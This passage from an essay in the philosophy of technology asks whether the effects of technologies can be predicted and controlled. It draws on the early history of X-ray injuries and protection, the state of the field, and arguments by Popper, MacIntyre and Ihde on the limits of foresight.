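# Can the consequences of advanced technologies be predicted and controlled? The debate in the philosophy of technology

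## What would it mean to predict or control a technology?

Philosophy of technology studies what technology is, what kind of knowledge it uses, and how it affects people and societies. Governments and the public regularly ask philosophers in the field what a new device or process will do once people use it, and whether anyone will be able to control it if the effects are bad. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how well anyone can answer these questions.

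Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe particular harms are. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. Both arose in the 1970s in response to public worry about new technologies, and *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* traces both to a lack of knowledge about what technology does.

Part of the philosophical disagreement is about what "predict" and "control" mean. Each word covers several tasks, and someone may succeed at one while failing at the others. The history of X-rays helps distinguish these tasks because doctors began using X-rays within months of their discovery, and historians can date most of what followed.

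### What there is to predict

A forecast about a technology may concern any of five things:

1. whether someone will invent it;
2. how well it will perform;
3. how people will use it;
4. what harm or good will follow;
5. how people's values will change in response, and so how they will judge the results.

In most of the philosophical debate, predicting a technology's consequences means predicting use, effects and values. Being good at forecasting inventions or their performance doesn't necessarily make someone good at this.

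Nobody predicted X-rays. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them by chance in November 1895 (Doll, 1995, *Hazards of ionising radiation*). Other physicists had probably produced similar rays earlier, one of them in 1890, without realising what they were, according to Lambert's chapter *Radiation*, in a history of early warnings about environmental and health hazards.

Performance was easier to predict, at least in outline. Röntgen reported in his first paper that a hand held before a fluorescent screen shows its bones clearly. It was harder to predict how far the equipment would improve. Early tubes commonly needed exposures of more than an hour, and the hot-cathode tube, which greatly reduced the dose to patients and operators, did not arrive until 1913.

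Röntgen also saw at once that X-rays would be valuable for medical diagnosis, which became their main use, and he sent a picture of his wife's hand to prominent scientists. But in 1896, after reports of injuries had led some physicians to suspect that the rays could treat disease, a Chicago patient with breast cancer received them as a treatment. Later, beauty shops used X-rays to remove unwanted hair, and doctors used them on children with ringworm. In the 1940s and 1950s nearly every shoe shop had an X-ray machine for fitting children's shoes, though Lambert remarks that the machines did little more than keep the children amused. Ihde (1999), in *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments*, holds that technologies in general can end up with uses their designers never intended.

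Values also changed. Early users assumed that radiation was harmless because nobody could see or feel it, but a century later that same fact was a standard explanation for why people feared it. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed an exposure limit for workers that comes to very roughly 700 millisieverts a year (the millisievert is a unit of radiation dose), while the limit Lambert gives as current is 20. Some of that change reflects better knowledge of cancer, and some probably reflects what people are willing to put up with. The vocabulary changed as well. In 1936 the German Röntgen Society raised a monument to 169 "martyrs" of radiation work, and in 1995 Doll objected that "victims" would be the better word, since these people had not known what might happen to them. A forecaster in 1896 who knew exactly how many people would die would still not have known how later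 generations would judge those deaths.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much people can say about a technology's harms depends on whether they face risk, uncertainty or ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. Everyday speech calls all three "uncertainty", but the distinction matters in practice because people can prepare for outcomes they can list, even without knowing the probabilities.

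The users of X-rays began in ignorance and took about sixty years to overcome it. Doll dates the steps. Within three months of the discovery, an experimenter had lost a patch of hair by trying to detect a coin through his head. Within a year, many workers had burned their hands. Burns were now a known outcome, but their cause was disputed, and serious people blamed electric charges, ozone, ultraviolet light or particles of platinum from the tube. In 1900, experiments on rats showed that the rays themselves were the cause. Skin cancer was reported in 1902, on hands that already had chronic dermatitis, and four cases of leukaemia after prolonged exposure were reported in 1911. Ihde notes that documented burns, cancers and deaths had accumulated by that year.

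None of this gave anyone a probability. Epidemiologists then worked almost entirely on infectious disease, and doctors learned about radiation from case reports and animals. The link with leukaemia stayed controversial until 1944, when a comparison of death notices found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of deaths among American radiologists against 0.44% among other physicians. As late as 1956, national committees in Britain and the United States concluded that they could not yet quantify the danger of small doses. Estimates came mainly from a study that followed about 120,000 people who had been living in Hiroshima or Nagasaki in 1950, but Lambert reports that within twenty years experts came to see the risk as four to five times larger than they had thought. The estimates also rest on people who received high doses quickly, so the figures for low doses depend on assuming a straight-line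 relationship between dose and effect.

Doll's history also shows that people may not notice their own ignorance. From 1928 until the atomic bombs of 1945, specialists believed they had found a way to use radiation without danger to operators or lasting harm to patients. They thought that avoiding visible tissue damage would also avoid cancer.

### Unintended and unanticipated

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "unanticipated consequences" for outcomes of deliberate action that nobody foresaw. Later writers mostly say "unintended consequences", as if the two meant the same. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) explains that unanticipated consequences are always unintended, but not all unintended consequences are unanticipated, because a person can foresee a harm, not want it, and go ahead anyway. The paper cites a complaint by the scholars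 Parvin and Pollock that the word "unintended" lets people disown consequences they could easily have foreseen.

The burns of 1896 were both unintended and unanticipated. The burns that Charles Eller, an American dentist, suffered in 1918 are harder to classify. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator* (1920), Eller describes buying a machine and hearing "over and over again" that he needed no lead screen beyond the protector around the tube. A year later his fingers blistered, and he had to close his office for weeks. Nobody intended this, and Eller did not anticipate it, but the radiological societies had anticipated exactly this kind of injury. The people who sold him the machine either had not learned of the danger or did not mention it. A claim that a harm was unforeseeable therefore has to specify who could not have foreseen it, and after how much investigation.

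People who develop technologies often do not look for their consequences. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American institutions; nine of the researchers had released products to the public. The researchers generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but they rarely did so. They had no formal method for it, and publishing quickly helped their careers. A sample of 20 cannot give a rate for the whole profession, but it suggests that some ignorance about consequences persists because nobody has set aside time to reduce it.

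### What there is to control

Control also comes at different levels. People may try to control a single device by shielding it, redesigning it or restricting who operates it. They may also try to control how a technology develops, by favouring some designs and lines of research over others, or to decide whether it is developed at all.

The means of controlling the X-ray machine was in print from the start, since Röntgen's first paper reported that lead 1.5 millimetres thick is practically opaque to the rays. In 1897 a medical report described a man whose abdominal pains came back whenever he resumed his experiments and stopped once he shielded his body with lead. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, devised a simple test for the casing of a tube, which was adequate if a photographic plate outside it did not fog within seven minutes. He also published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904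 urging doctors to keep exposures low.

The German Radiological Society did not publish the first formal rules until 1913. The British society recommended a code of practice in 1915, which, according to Doll, people seem to have largely ignored. International recommendations followed in 1928 and binding British regulations in 1961. Protection also faced practical obstacles. *Gonad shielding in pelvic radiography* reports that plain lead dirtied the hands and creased with use until a Viennese radiologist covered lead foil with rubber in 1903. Some of the protective equipment on sale didn't work. *Ineffectual Protection in Radiology* (1913) describes "lead glass" from a leading manufacturer that was ordinary glass, and a pair of spectacles in which only one of the lenses stopped the rays.

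The profession largely ignored the danger of X-rays to many dentists, patients and shoe-shop assistants for decades, but the risk to regular medical users seems to have fallen quickly. In *Early X-ray workers*, Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015) compared a memorial book of radiation victims with the membership lists of early X-ray societies to estimate how many people used the rays and how likely a beginner was to eventually die from them. They put the chance at 10–25% for someone who started in 1896, 1–2% for someone who started between 1900 and 1908, and nearly zero by 1935. They call the figures for 1896 somewhat speculative, and their method cannot count people outside the medical societies, such as beauticians. Most of the fall came before any society had published rules, and they attribute it to both better equipment and changed behaviour. Deaths continued long afterwards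 because the disease was slow. Workers who died of skin cancer did so on average thirty years after they began, so a death in the 1920s could result from exposures in the 1890s.

The X-ray record also shows control over direction, though this is harder to see. The hot-cathode tube moved the technology towards lower doses. British guidance of 1993 told obstetricians not to consider X-rays if another diagnostic tool was available, advice that is useful only if someone has developed such a tool. Ihde wants public policy to steer technology deliberately by funding several lines of development at once, and he complains that there has been little research on energy sources other than nuclear and fossil fuels.

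Ihde uses the Amish, a religious community in North America, as an example of control over whether to have a technology at all. They examine each new technology for its effect on their community's values, and have accepted in-line skates and refused television. This gives them real control over which technologies they adopt, but not over which ones exist, since other people invented television and went on making it. To prevent a technology from existing, everyone capable of producing it would have to hold back. If Röntgen had kept silent about X-rays, he would most likely only have delayed their discovery, since other physicists had probably made them before he did without recognising them.

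### The strong question and the weak one

The question "Can we predict and control technology?" has a strong and a weak version. The strong question is whether complete prediction and control are possible. The weak question is whether people can know and do enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

For X-rays, the answer to the strong question is no, because nobody in 1896 could have foreseen leukaemia, the use of X-rays in shoe shops and the dose limits of the 1990s. The answer to the weak question is more mixed. Burns appeared within months, and the right thickness of lead had already been published, so users could have avoided many injuries without any theory of cancer. But until 1900 a careful person could believe that ozone or static electricity did the damage, and a lead screen might then have seemed pointless. Protection against the slow effects of small doses also required knowledge that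 did not exist before the middle of the twentieth century. The answer therefore depends on what counts as "enough", so the weak question is really several questions with different thresholds.

Ihde separates prediction from control. He thinks prediction is perhaps impossible "if the aim is full prognosis", but that stopping there would invite a policy of letting anyone build anything. He instead offers working rules. One is to expect side effects from any intrusion into the body, based on past cases, without claiming to know which ones. Another is to investigate the first bad signs immediately and err on the side of early caution. He concedes that people can use such rules to anticipate the sort of thing that will happen, but not the particulars.

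Much of the dispute comes from answering a broad question about prediction or control when the question was about a particular danger, or the reverse. Even if nobody can list every future use of a device, a regulator may still be able to stop it from burning people. Likewise, regulators' success in controlling one danger does not show that society controls the course of invention.

The main positions divide partly along this line. Sceptics about foresight, such as Ihde, hold that technologies have too many possible uses for anyone to predict all their effects. Defenders of the autonomous technology thesis, the best known of whom is the French thinker Jacques Ellul, hold that technological development follows its own course rather than human choice. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to change only early on, when people do not yet know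 its harms, and has become hard to change by the time they learn them. Others worry about catastrophic effects in particular, fearing that people gain the power to cause them before they know about them. Supporters of technology assessment and regulation reply that organised study and enforceable rules have reduced many specific dangers to a level people accept. Some, including Collingridge in his practical advice, hold that good decisions depend less on foresight than on choosing technologies that let people find and correct their mistakes.

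## Why is the philosophy of technology weaker than the philosophy of science?

The philosophy of technology is a small and divided field, which may help explain why these disputes remain unsettled. Its members have complained about its condition for decades. They often compare it with the philosophy of science, which studies how scientists explain, predict and test. The comparison might suggest that if the specialists have no reliable way to predict what a technology will do, perhaps nobody could have one.

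"Weaker" has three senses here. A field is institutionally weak if it has few societies, journals and university posts. It is theoretically weak if its members do not agree on questions or methods, and predictively weak if it does not explain how to foresee effects. Evidence of one weakness is not necessarily evidence of another.

### Institutions, theories and foresight

The journal *Philosophy of Science* has appeared since 1934, but philosophers of technology organised much later. Their international society dates from 1983 according to Brey's *Philosophy of Technology* (1996), or from 1976 according to Val Dusek's *Philosophy of Technology: An Introduction* (2006). Brey, who was reviewing three new anthologies, found that the field had no regularly appearing journals, that few philosophy programmes took it seriously, and that mainstream philosophers knew little about it. The contributors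 to one anthology, which came from a British conference, were mostly established in other parts of philosophy and tended to ignore all earlier work on technology.

Some of this weakness was deliberate. Paul Durbin, the society's founder, preferred the label "philosophy and technology" because it kept the society open to anyone interested. Durbin (2006) recalls in *Philosophy of Technology* that some colleagues wanted "at all costs" to stop the subject from becoming an academic specialty. Since some of the subject's leading figures didn't want academic posts, the shortage of posts is poor evidence about how hard the subject is.

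Brey's complaint about journals is now out of date. *Techné*'s special issues from 2013 to 2019 cover subjects from phone use while driving to social robots. *Philosophy and Technology* published 87 articles in 2023, according to the aggregator Researcher.Life. The citation site Exaly ranks it 11th among 1,046 philosophy journals, though many of the citations counted may come from outside philosophy.

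Nobody seems to have counted papers, journals or academic posts in both fields on the same basis. IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, has 172 records under the heading *Philosophy of technology*, which is at best a partial count. Citation studies have identified the central journals and most influential authors in the philosophy of science (*The visibility of philosophy of science in the sciences, 1980-2018* lists several of these studies), but there appear to be no equivalent studies for the philosophy of technology. Some research also treats the two fields as one, including *Visualized Analysis of the Philosophical Study of Science and Technology in China*, which covers papers from five Chinese journals between 2000 and 2020.

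The evidence of theoretical weakness is stronger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* entry, investigators do not generally agree on the field's central topics, questions, aims or authors, or even on what technology is. Ellul used the word for any method shaped by the demand for efficiency, including much of what managers and politicians do. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger meant a way in which the world shows itself to people. Others mean machines and processes that engineers design with the help of science. Two philosophers who disagree about whether "technology" has predictable effects may therefore be talking about different things. Philosophers of science have a more settled idea of what they are debating, although they too have deep disagreements. Durbin notes that, ever since Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book, critics have attacked the idea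 that scientific knowledge accumulates.

Brey (2010), in *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn*, reports that theories and methods for assessing the ethics of a new technology in advance "hardly exist", so ethicists' assessments are often speculative. He attributes this partly to a lack of theory: philosophers were writing about what online communication does to friendship without a developed account of friendship, or of how a device might affect it. Such writers may describe a change accurately after it has happened, but they have little basis for predicting the next device's effects.

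### How philosophers came to overlook technology

Modern science grew out of philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* (Franssen, van de Poel et al., 2026) points out that Galileo, Huygens and Newton answered questions that philosophers had been asking since antiquity. Philosophers kept paying attention to science as it became independent, but they never had such a connection with engineers.

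Ernst Kapp's 1877 book, the first with "philosophy of technology" in its title, explained tools as extensions of the human body. The encyclopedia entry *Philosophy of Technology* gives his examples: the hammer extends the fist, the camera the eye, and the railway the circulation of the blood. This theory explains what tools are and where they come from, but it helps little in predicting their effects, such as what a railway will do to a town.

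In 1994 the American philosopher Carl Mitcham divided the philosophy of technology into two historical traditions. Writers in the engineering tradition use technology to explain human life and culture, and generally approve of it. Those in the humanities tradition start from human purposes and culture and ask how technology affects them, generally with alarm. Mitcham put Kapp in the engineering tradition, although Kapp was a philologist and historian. Franssen and colleagues doubt that the engineering group has much in common besides a lack of contact with established philosophy. They say the humanities group, which includes Ellul and Heidegger, treated technology like a "black box" and mostly had little first-hand knowledge of engineering. The people most interested in technology's effects on society therefore often knew too little engineering to explain how a particular machine would produce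 them.

Another obstacle was the belief that technology is merely applied science. If engineers only apply scientific results, philosophers who have explained how scientists justify those results have nothing left to explain, except perhaps the ethics of using them. A separate philosophy of technology then seems unnecessary.

People often associate this belief with Mario Bunge, an Argentine physicist and philosopher, but his 1966 view was more careful. Bunge distinguished two kinds of technological theory. A substantive theory is about the thing acted on, such as the wings in a theory of lift, and is largely an application of science. An operative theory is about the action itself, such as what controllers and pilots should do in a theory of air traffic management. Operative theories borrow the methods of science, such as modelling and testing against data, but they arise in applied research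 and do not follow from any scientific theory. So even Bunge's account left philosophers of technology something to study.

In the 1960s other philosophers, including Henryk Skolimowski and Herbert Simon, distinguished technology from science more sharply. The two argued, in nearly the same words, that scientists study how things are while engineers are concerned with how things are to be. Later work on what engineers know supported this distinction. Much of their knowledge, according to the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto, takes the form "If one wants to achieve X, one should do Y", and philosophers still dispute whether such a statement can be true or false. Franssen has also argued that when engineers weigh safety against cost and weight, they face a problem like the one in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into a collective one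 can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. If the parallel holds, there is often no strictly best design, and a forecaster cannot predict from technical knowledge alone which design engineers will choose.

These are real theoretical results that philosophers of science would probably not have reached by studying physics, but they are mostly about intended outcomes. For example, the rule "If you want a picture of the bones, expose the plate for an hour" can be correct without mentioning that an hour of X-rays can burn the patient.

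### The turn to cases

From the 1920s into the 1980s, the humanities tradition dominated the philosophy of technology. Brey (2010) lists three complaints that ended this period: philosophers in the tradition dwelt on technology's harms, portrayed its development as unstoppable, and wrote about technology as a whole while saying little about any particular technology.

The next phase is called the empirical turn, though Brey thinks there were two. Some philosophers, including Don Ihde and Andrew Feenberg, continued to ask what technology does to people but began to study particular devices and draw on sociological studies of how engineers and users shape them. Others, led by Joseph Pitt, Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, objected that the field was not really about technology. They wanted philosophers to describe engineering itself, including design, artefacts and technical knowledge, and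 to leave social consequences for later. By 2009 this second group had a handbook of 1,472 pages. The applied ethics of technology developed alongside both, largely independently.

The empirical turn made the field more rigorous and gave it better evidence, but it also weakened the case for general forecasts. The older critics had held that modern technology has necessary consequences wherever people use it, which would make its effects fairly predictable, at least in outline. The case studies suggested instead that the same technology could develop differently and have different effects in different settings. Meanwhile, the part of the field that came to look most like the philosophy of science had largely stopped asking about social consequences. Brey worried that this group and the philosophers still studying those consequences would drift apart, since a theory of how consequences arise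 needs an account of both the device and the society that adopts it.

### Thirty years of verdicts

Philosophers of technology have repeatedly assessed their field's progress. When Brey asked in 1996 whether it was a mature discipline, he answered "Yes and no". It had raised important questions and met philosophical standards of rigour, but it remained fragmented, with few issues or approaches that most of its members shared. Ihde's review *Has the Philosophy of Technology Arrived?* (2004) drew on some fifty recent books and described the philosophies of science and technology as twentieth-century inventions with somewhat different traditions and sometimes different questions. This suggests that they differ more in their interests than in their strength. Dusek was more critical in 2006 and thought the philosophy of technology had hardly consolidated. Durbin's history of the same year has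 a part called "The Field Refuses to Jell". Dusek blamed the field's mix of subjects, because specialists in ethics and politics rarely know the philosophy of science well, and vice versa.

By 2010 Brey was more optimistic about the field. He thought it was maturing well, but it had few widely accepted theories of how technology and society affect each other, and he knew of no single-author book since the empirical turn that set out general theories and methods for technology ethics. Hansson (2012), in *De-Marginalizing the Philosophy of Technology*, held other philosophers partly responsible. Their debates already involve technology, from computers as models of the mind to the ethics of new medical treatments, but they do not give it sustained attention. Bantwal Rao (2022), in *The Use of Examples in Philosophy of Technology*, still called the field "emerging" and "inchoate".

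Franssen and colleagues, who revised their survey in July 2026, report an enormous increase in ethical work on particular technologies, above all digital ones. But they write that the worlds of philosophers and engineers "still barely touch". They judge that the social consequences of technological decisions are "almost impossible to foresee" and to trace back to particular decisions. Over these thirty years, the complaint about missing journals became outdated, but the complaints about shared theory and foresight persisted.

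### Prediction in the laboratory and in society

Philosophers of science can study prediction where it works best. In the simplest case, a scientist deduces a result from a general law and the starting conditions, then checks it. For example, the share of an X-ray beam that gets through a sheet of lead depends on the energy of the rays and the thickness of the lead. Rollins could test a tube's casing with a photographic plate, change the casing if the plate fogged, and try again. Publishing a prediction doesn't change the share of the rays that the lead absorbs.

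Nobody has a comparable law for predicting how many shoe shops will buy an X-ray machine. Buyers respond to prices, fashions and one another. They also respond to news of harm, so an accurate estimate may soon become inaccurate. Suppose someone in 1896 had correctly estimated the chance that a person starting X-ray work that year would eventually die from the rays, and had applied it to people who would start in 1905. By Kemerink and colleagues' estimates, the forecast would have been many times too high, because the danger fell so quickly in those years.

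The effects of a technology tend to emerge across a whole society, far from the people who made the decisions. This makes a forecast hard to check even afterwards, because there is no otherwise identical society without the technology to compare with. Some philosophers, including van de Poel, therefore propose treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment and asking under what conditions it is morally acceptable. Occasionally a technology also changes the concepts needed to describe its effects. When mechanical ventilators began to keep patients breathing after all brain activity had stopped, people needed the new concept of brain death to decide how to treat them. Nobody could have predicted the number of brain-dead patients before that concept existed. Karl Popper argued that prediction is also limited in principle, because nobody can predict today what people will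 only learn later.

The contrast depends on how far a forecaster can isolate the thing being predicted from everything else, so it does not exactly follow the boundary between science and technology. Engineers predict the strength of a bridge or the output of a tube very well because a technology's performance is often easy to isolate, while its effects on society rarely are. Epidemiologists and economists also study people who react to what they learn, and philosophers of science examine their methods too.

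### From a weak field to an unpredictable technology

Suppose, then, that the philosophy of technology is weak in all three senses. Does it follow that nobody can predict technology's consequences?

The philosophy of technology looks weaker partly because people ask the two fields for different things. Philosophers of science explain what makes a prediction good and leave the predicting to scientists, and nobody thinks less of them for not forecasting discoveries. Brey (2010) holds that philosophers of technology have asked three questions: what technology is, how to understand and evaluate its consequences, and how people should act in relation to it. Only the first closely resembles what philosophers of science ask about science. The other two call for judgements about the world and advice on what to do. The philosophy of science would also look weak if governments asked it which discoveries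 to expect and how to prepare for them.

Most of what people know about the effects of particular technologies comes from disciplines other than philosophy. A comparison of death notices established the link between X-rays and leukaemia, and a better philosophy of technology would probably not have established it sooner.

The field's weakness also has causes unrelated to whether technology is predictable. Philosophers had old ties to science but none to engineering. The view that technology is applied science made a separate philosophy of technology look redundant, and some of the field's founders resisted turning it into a profession.

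A pessimist can reply that the field may be weak partly because technology is unpredictable. People who demand forecasts that nobody could supply will be disappointed with the field. The complaint about foresight persisted through thirty years of institutional growth, which gives this reply some support, but not much, because few philosophers spent those years trying to build forecasting methods. To show that unpredictability held the field back, the pessimist first needs evidence that technology is unpredictable, and that evidence has to come from arguments of principle or the record of actual forecasts rather than from the state of the field.

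### What a stronger field could add

Even if philosophers will never be the main forecasters, a stronger field might help others forecast better. Brey (2010) proposes that philosophers develop scenarios that combine technical and ethical detail to make reasoned predictions about which moral issues will or could arise. In 2012 he developed a related proposal called anticipatory ethics. He also wants theories of how artefacts produce their effects and what other conditions those effects depend on.

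One of his examples shows how this might work. People who shop online travel into city centres less often, and critics have claimed that this weakens social cohesion. The claim combines a forecast about shopping, a forecast about travel, a theory of what holds a city together and a judgement that cohesion is worth protecting. A critic could be right about the shopping but wrong about the cohesion. Once somebody has separated these parts, a geographer can measure the travel, and people can argue about the values without presenting their disagreement as one about facts.

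Philosophers can also question which effects forecasters look for. Franssen and colleagues report the criticism that risk assessors concentrate on harms to health and safety, which they can calculate, and neglect "soft" social and psychological effects. An assessor who leaves those out may miss what people later care about most, even if the calculations are correct.

The engineer Andrzej Wierzbicki thinks the philosophy of technology mainly lacks technical detail rather than theory. In *Delays in Technology Development*, he argues that philosophers of technology are too general and judge products mainly in hindsight. He notes that almost all philosophers of mathematics are mathematicians, whereas almost all philosophers of technology come from the humanities or sociology. This matters for foresight because technologies develop slowly. Engineers worked out the principle of the mobile phone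 for military use in the 1940s, but the public didn't widely adopt it until the 1990s. Wierzbicki compares philosophers who wait for social effects to a passenger at an airport luggage belt, who would do better to stand where the bags first appear. Philosophers who followed a technology through its prototype, testing and move into industry could see earlier signs of its effects.

Wierzbicki gives an example from when manufacturers were adding satellite positioning to phones. Customers liked the feature and companies competed to improve it, but an ambitious interior minister could use it to track everyone. Wierzbicki could see that danger from what the phone did, without a general theory of technology and society.

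Wierzbicki's argument probably works better for some effects than for others. A device's specification can reveal a capacity for surveillance, but not whether customers will accept the device, and Wierzbicki himself attributes much of the long delay to public distrust and to firms protecting their markets. Someone inside the laboratory in the 1940s could have learned a great deal about radio but very little about how teenagers would use phones. The theories of friendship and society that Brey says are missing would be more useful for predicting that, if anyone can produce them.

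Brey did not compare scenarios with later events, and Wierzbicki did not check whether philosophers with engineering knowledge foresee more than their colleagues. To test these proposals, philosophers would have to write down specific expectations about a new technology, with reasons, and check years later which had come true.

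## Are there reasons of principle why effects cannot be foreseen?

Some arguments for pessimism about foresight do not depend on the state of the philosophy of technology. If one succeeds, it establishes a limit that more data and better methods cannot remove, so it matters exactly which forecasts it rules out. Karl Popper argued from the growth of knowledge, Alasdair MacIntyre from the invention of new concepts, and Ihde from the many uses of a single device. A fourth argument, with no single author, is that people react to forecasts about themselves.

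### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, was attacking what he called historicism, the attempt to find laws or patterns in history and use them to predict its course. His main example was Karl Marx. Understanding Society's *Revisiting Popper* (2009), a blog post, compares the historicist's ambition to a "social physics" that would predict the total state of a society. Popper summarised his case against it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, examines the steps:

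1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails, because its basic aim is unattainable.

Few people would dispute step 1. McDonough gives the example of antibiotics, which changed history in ways that nobody could have foreseen.

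Popper's reason for step 2 is that people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. The word "only" makes this true by definition, but the claim rules out less than it seems to. A doctor running a drug trial does not know the result, but she may know that she will have one by spring and what the possible results are. She can then predict when knowledge will grow and on which question. Popper admitted that his remark was not a logical proof and said he had given a formal one elsewhere. McDonough traces Popper's confidence in step 2 to his view that the world is less orderly than physicists once thought. Popper contrasted clocks, which are regular and repairable, with clouds, which are not, and thought the world was more like a cloud. That is a claim about how the world happens to be, and it may be truer of some parts than of others.

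Step 3 holds only if the events in question depend on the knowledge nobody can predict. That condition was met in the case of the English economist Thomas Malthus, who forecast that population would outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. As McDonough explains, Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. But the number of forty-year-olds in a country twenty years from now depends mostly on how many twenty-year-olds live there today, and new ideas will probably make little difference to it. Critics have also objected that the growth of knowledge depends on historical conditions, so someone who understood those conditions might predict something about it.

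Popper accepted much of this. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, quotes him as saying that his earlier arguments had shown only that historicism was "a poor method", and that he refuted it later. He wrote that even the refutation allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. An article on Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he was describing tendencies and never claimed the outcome was inevitable. If that is right, Popper's argument does not apply to Marx.

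Popper's argument implies that no one can fully predict a device's long-term effects on society, because later discoveries will change both the device and the remedies for its harms. It also counts against the claim that a harm will never have a cure. People can still predict what an existing machine will do to those who use it as people do now. They can also project how fast a familiar kind of machine will improve without knowing which ideas will improve it, although the projection may fail if the ideas run out.

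### MacIntyre on the wheel

MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, gave a more precise version of Popper's second step in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. By the time the forecaster has described the rim, the spokes and the hub, he has invented it himself. The argument runs:

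1. To predict an invention, a person must say what it is.
2. To say what a radically new thing is, a person must work out the concept of it.
3. Working out the concept is the essential part of inventing the thing.
4. Therefore anyone able to predict a radically new invention has already invented it, and no future invention is left to predict.

MacIntyre includes the word "radically" to answer the objection that Jules Verne described flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane. He replies that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two, so the concept was new but not radically new. He adds that Verne was only foretelling, with no rational grounds for his prediction.

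It is hard to say when an invention counts as radically new. Someone who had seen logs roll under a heavy load might describe a wheel as a slice of log fixed beneath a sledge, which is also a combination of familiar things. Where the concept already exists, premise 3 is false. People had the idea of a flying machine centuries before anyone could build one, so a forecaster in 1890 could sensibly have asked when someone would succeed and how far the machine would fly.

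Premise 1 is also too strong, because people can predict an invention by describing what it will do. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. MacIntyre himself discusses a similar case, in which a chess player has an identical twin who always makes the same moves as him in the same endgames. If the player learns that his brother faced his current position yesterday, he can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother", but not that he will move the knight. So whether someone can predict a thing may depend on how they describe it, and a description of what a technology will do is enough for many decisions about it.

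The argument also applies to later work that depends on a new idea. In the 1930s the British mathematician Alan Turing proved a theorem that underlies much of computing. MacIntyre says that nobody could rationally have predicted the proof, and so nobody could have predicted the technology that depended on it. He also argues from mathematical logic that no computer program could predict which theorems mathematicians will prove. But the argument stops applying once the idea exists. After Turing's proof, it was still hard to predict what computers would do to office work, but no longer for the reason MacIntyre gives.

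### MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability

MacIntyre lists three more reasons why human affairs are unpredictable, which are more relevant to the effects of existing technologies. First, people cannot predict their own decisions before making them. An observer may be able to predict someone else's decision, but not his own future actions or how they will affect that person. Second, people try to outguess one another, and often benefit from misleading others. Third, small accidents can have large results, as when a cold kept Napoleon from taking full command at Waterloo.

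MacIntyre illustrates the difficulty with a computer simulation of the Vietnam War that two political scientists, Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell, published in 1968. They relied on official American figures, which MacIntyre says the military had systematically falsified, and then the Tet Offensive upset their predictions. Milstein and Mitchell proposed to include the causes of the offensive in future studies. MacIntyre objects that there is no complete list of the relevant factors at the start of such a situation. He contrasts the real Battle of Gettysburg with a board game of it, which a moderately good player can win on the Confederate side. The player knows which units will take part and where they will fight, while General Lee did not know that this was the battle he was about to fight.

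A historian of technology has the same advantage as the player, so harms that seem obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious at the time. Still, some forecasts are useful even when the list of factors is incomplete. A simulation that leaves out Tet may be useless for predicting who will win the war but quite good for estimating how much fuel an army will use next month.

MacIntyre agrees that much of social life is predictable. People keep to timetables, statistical patterns hold even when nobody knows their causes, and both nature and society have causal regularities. He thinks the best generalisations about society hold "characteristically and for the most part", and that researchers cannot say exactly where these generalisations stop holding. He also separates prediction from explanation, since people may be able to explain an event they could not have predicted.

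He seems to have held a stronger view earlier. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he concluded that social scientists could not construct scientific explanations at all, because the things they study are not predictable enough. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that this would make any social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the paper but attributed the unpredictability to people's interpretations of themselves, which are part of what makes social events what they are. This matters for technology because people's reactions to a device depend partly on what they take it to be, as the changing attitudes to X-rays showed.

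One objection to MacIntyre's argument is that if nobody can predict radical new ideas, nobody can rule out an idea that would make society predictable. MacIntyre replies that he cannot prove this wrong, but cannot make sense of it either. He also has a practical reason for doubting it. Anyone trying to make society predictable would need an organisation that was both predictable and effective, and studies of management suggest that effective organisations must leave their members room to improvise. His conclusion is therefore partly empirical, and weaker than the wheel example by itself might suggest.

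### Ihde on multistability

Effects are also hard to foresee because people find new uses for old devices. Ihde calls technologies "multistable", meaning that one artefact can settle into several uses and meanings. A shoemaker's hammer is for driving nails, but it can also become an art object, a murder weapon or a paperweight. The telephone and the typewriter began as aids for people with poor hearing or sight, a purpose that became marginal once offices adopted them. At Ihde's university, people first used e-mail to send memoranda, then to avoid missing each other's phone calls, and later to pass on chain letters and computer viruses.

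Ihde compares the mistake of inferring use from design to the "intentional fallacy" in literary criticism, the mistake of treating an author's intention as the meaning of a work. He calls it the "designer fallacy". His argument about philosophers can be set out as follows:

1. Every technology is multistable.
2. Therefore its design does not settle how people will use it or what the effects will be.
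3. To influence a technology's development, philosophers must evaluate it before people adopt it.
4. To evaluate it, they need to know its uses and effects.
5. Therefore they must give their guidance before they have the knowledge it requires.

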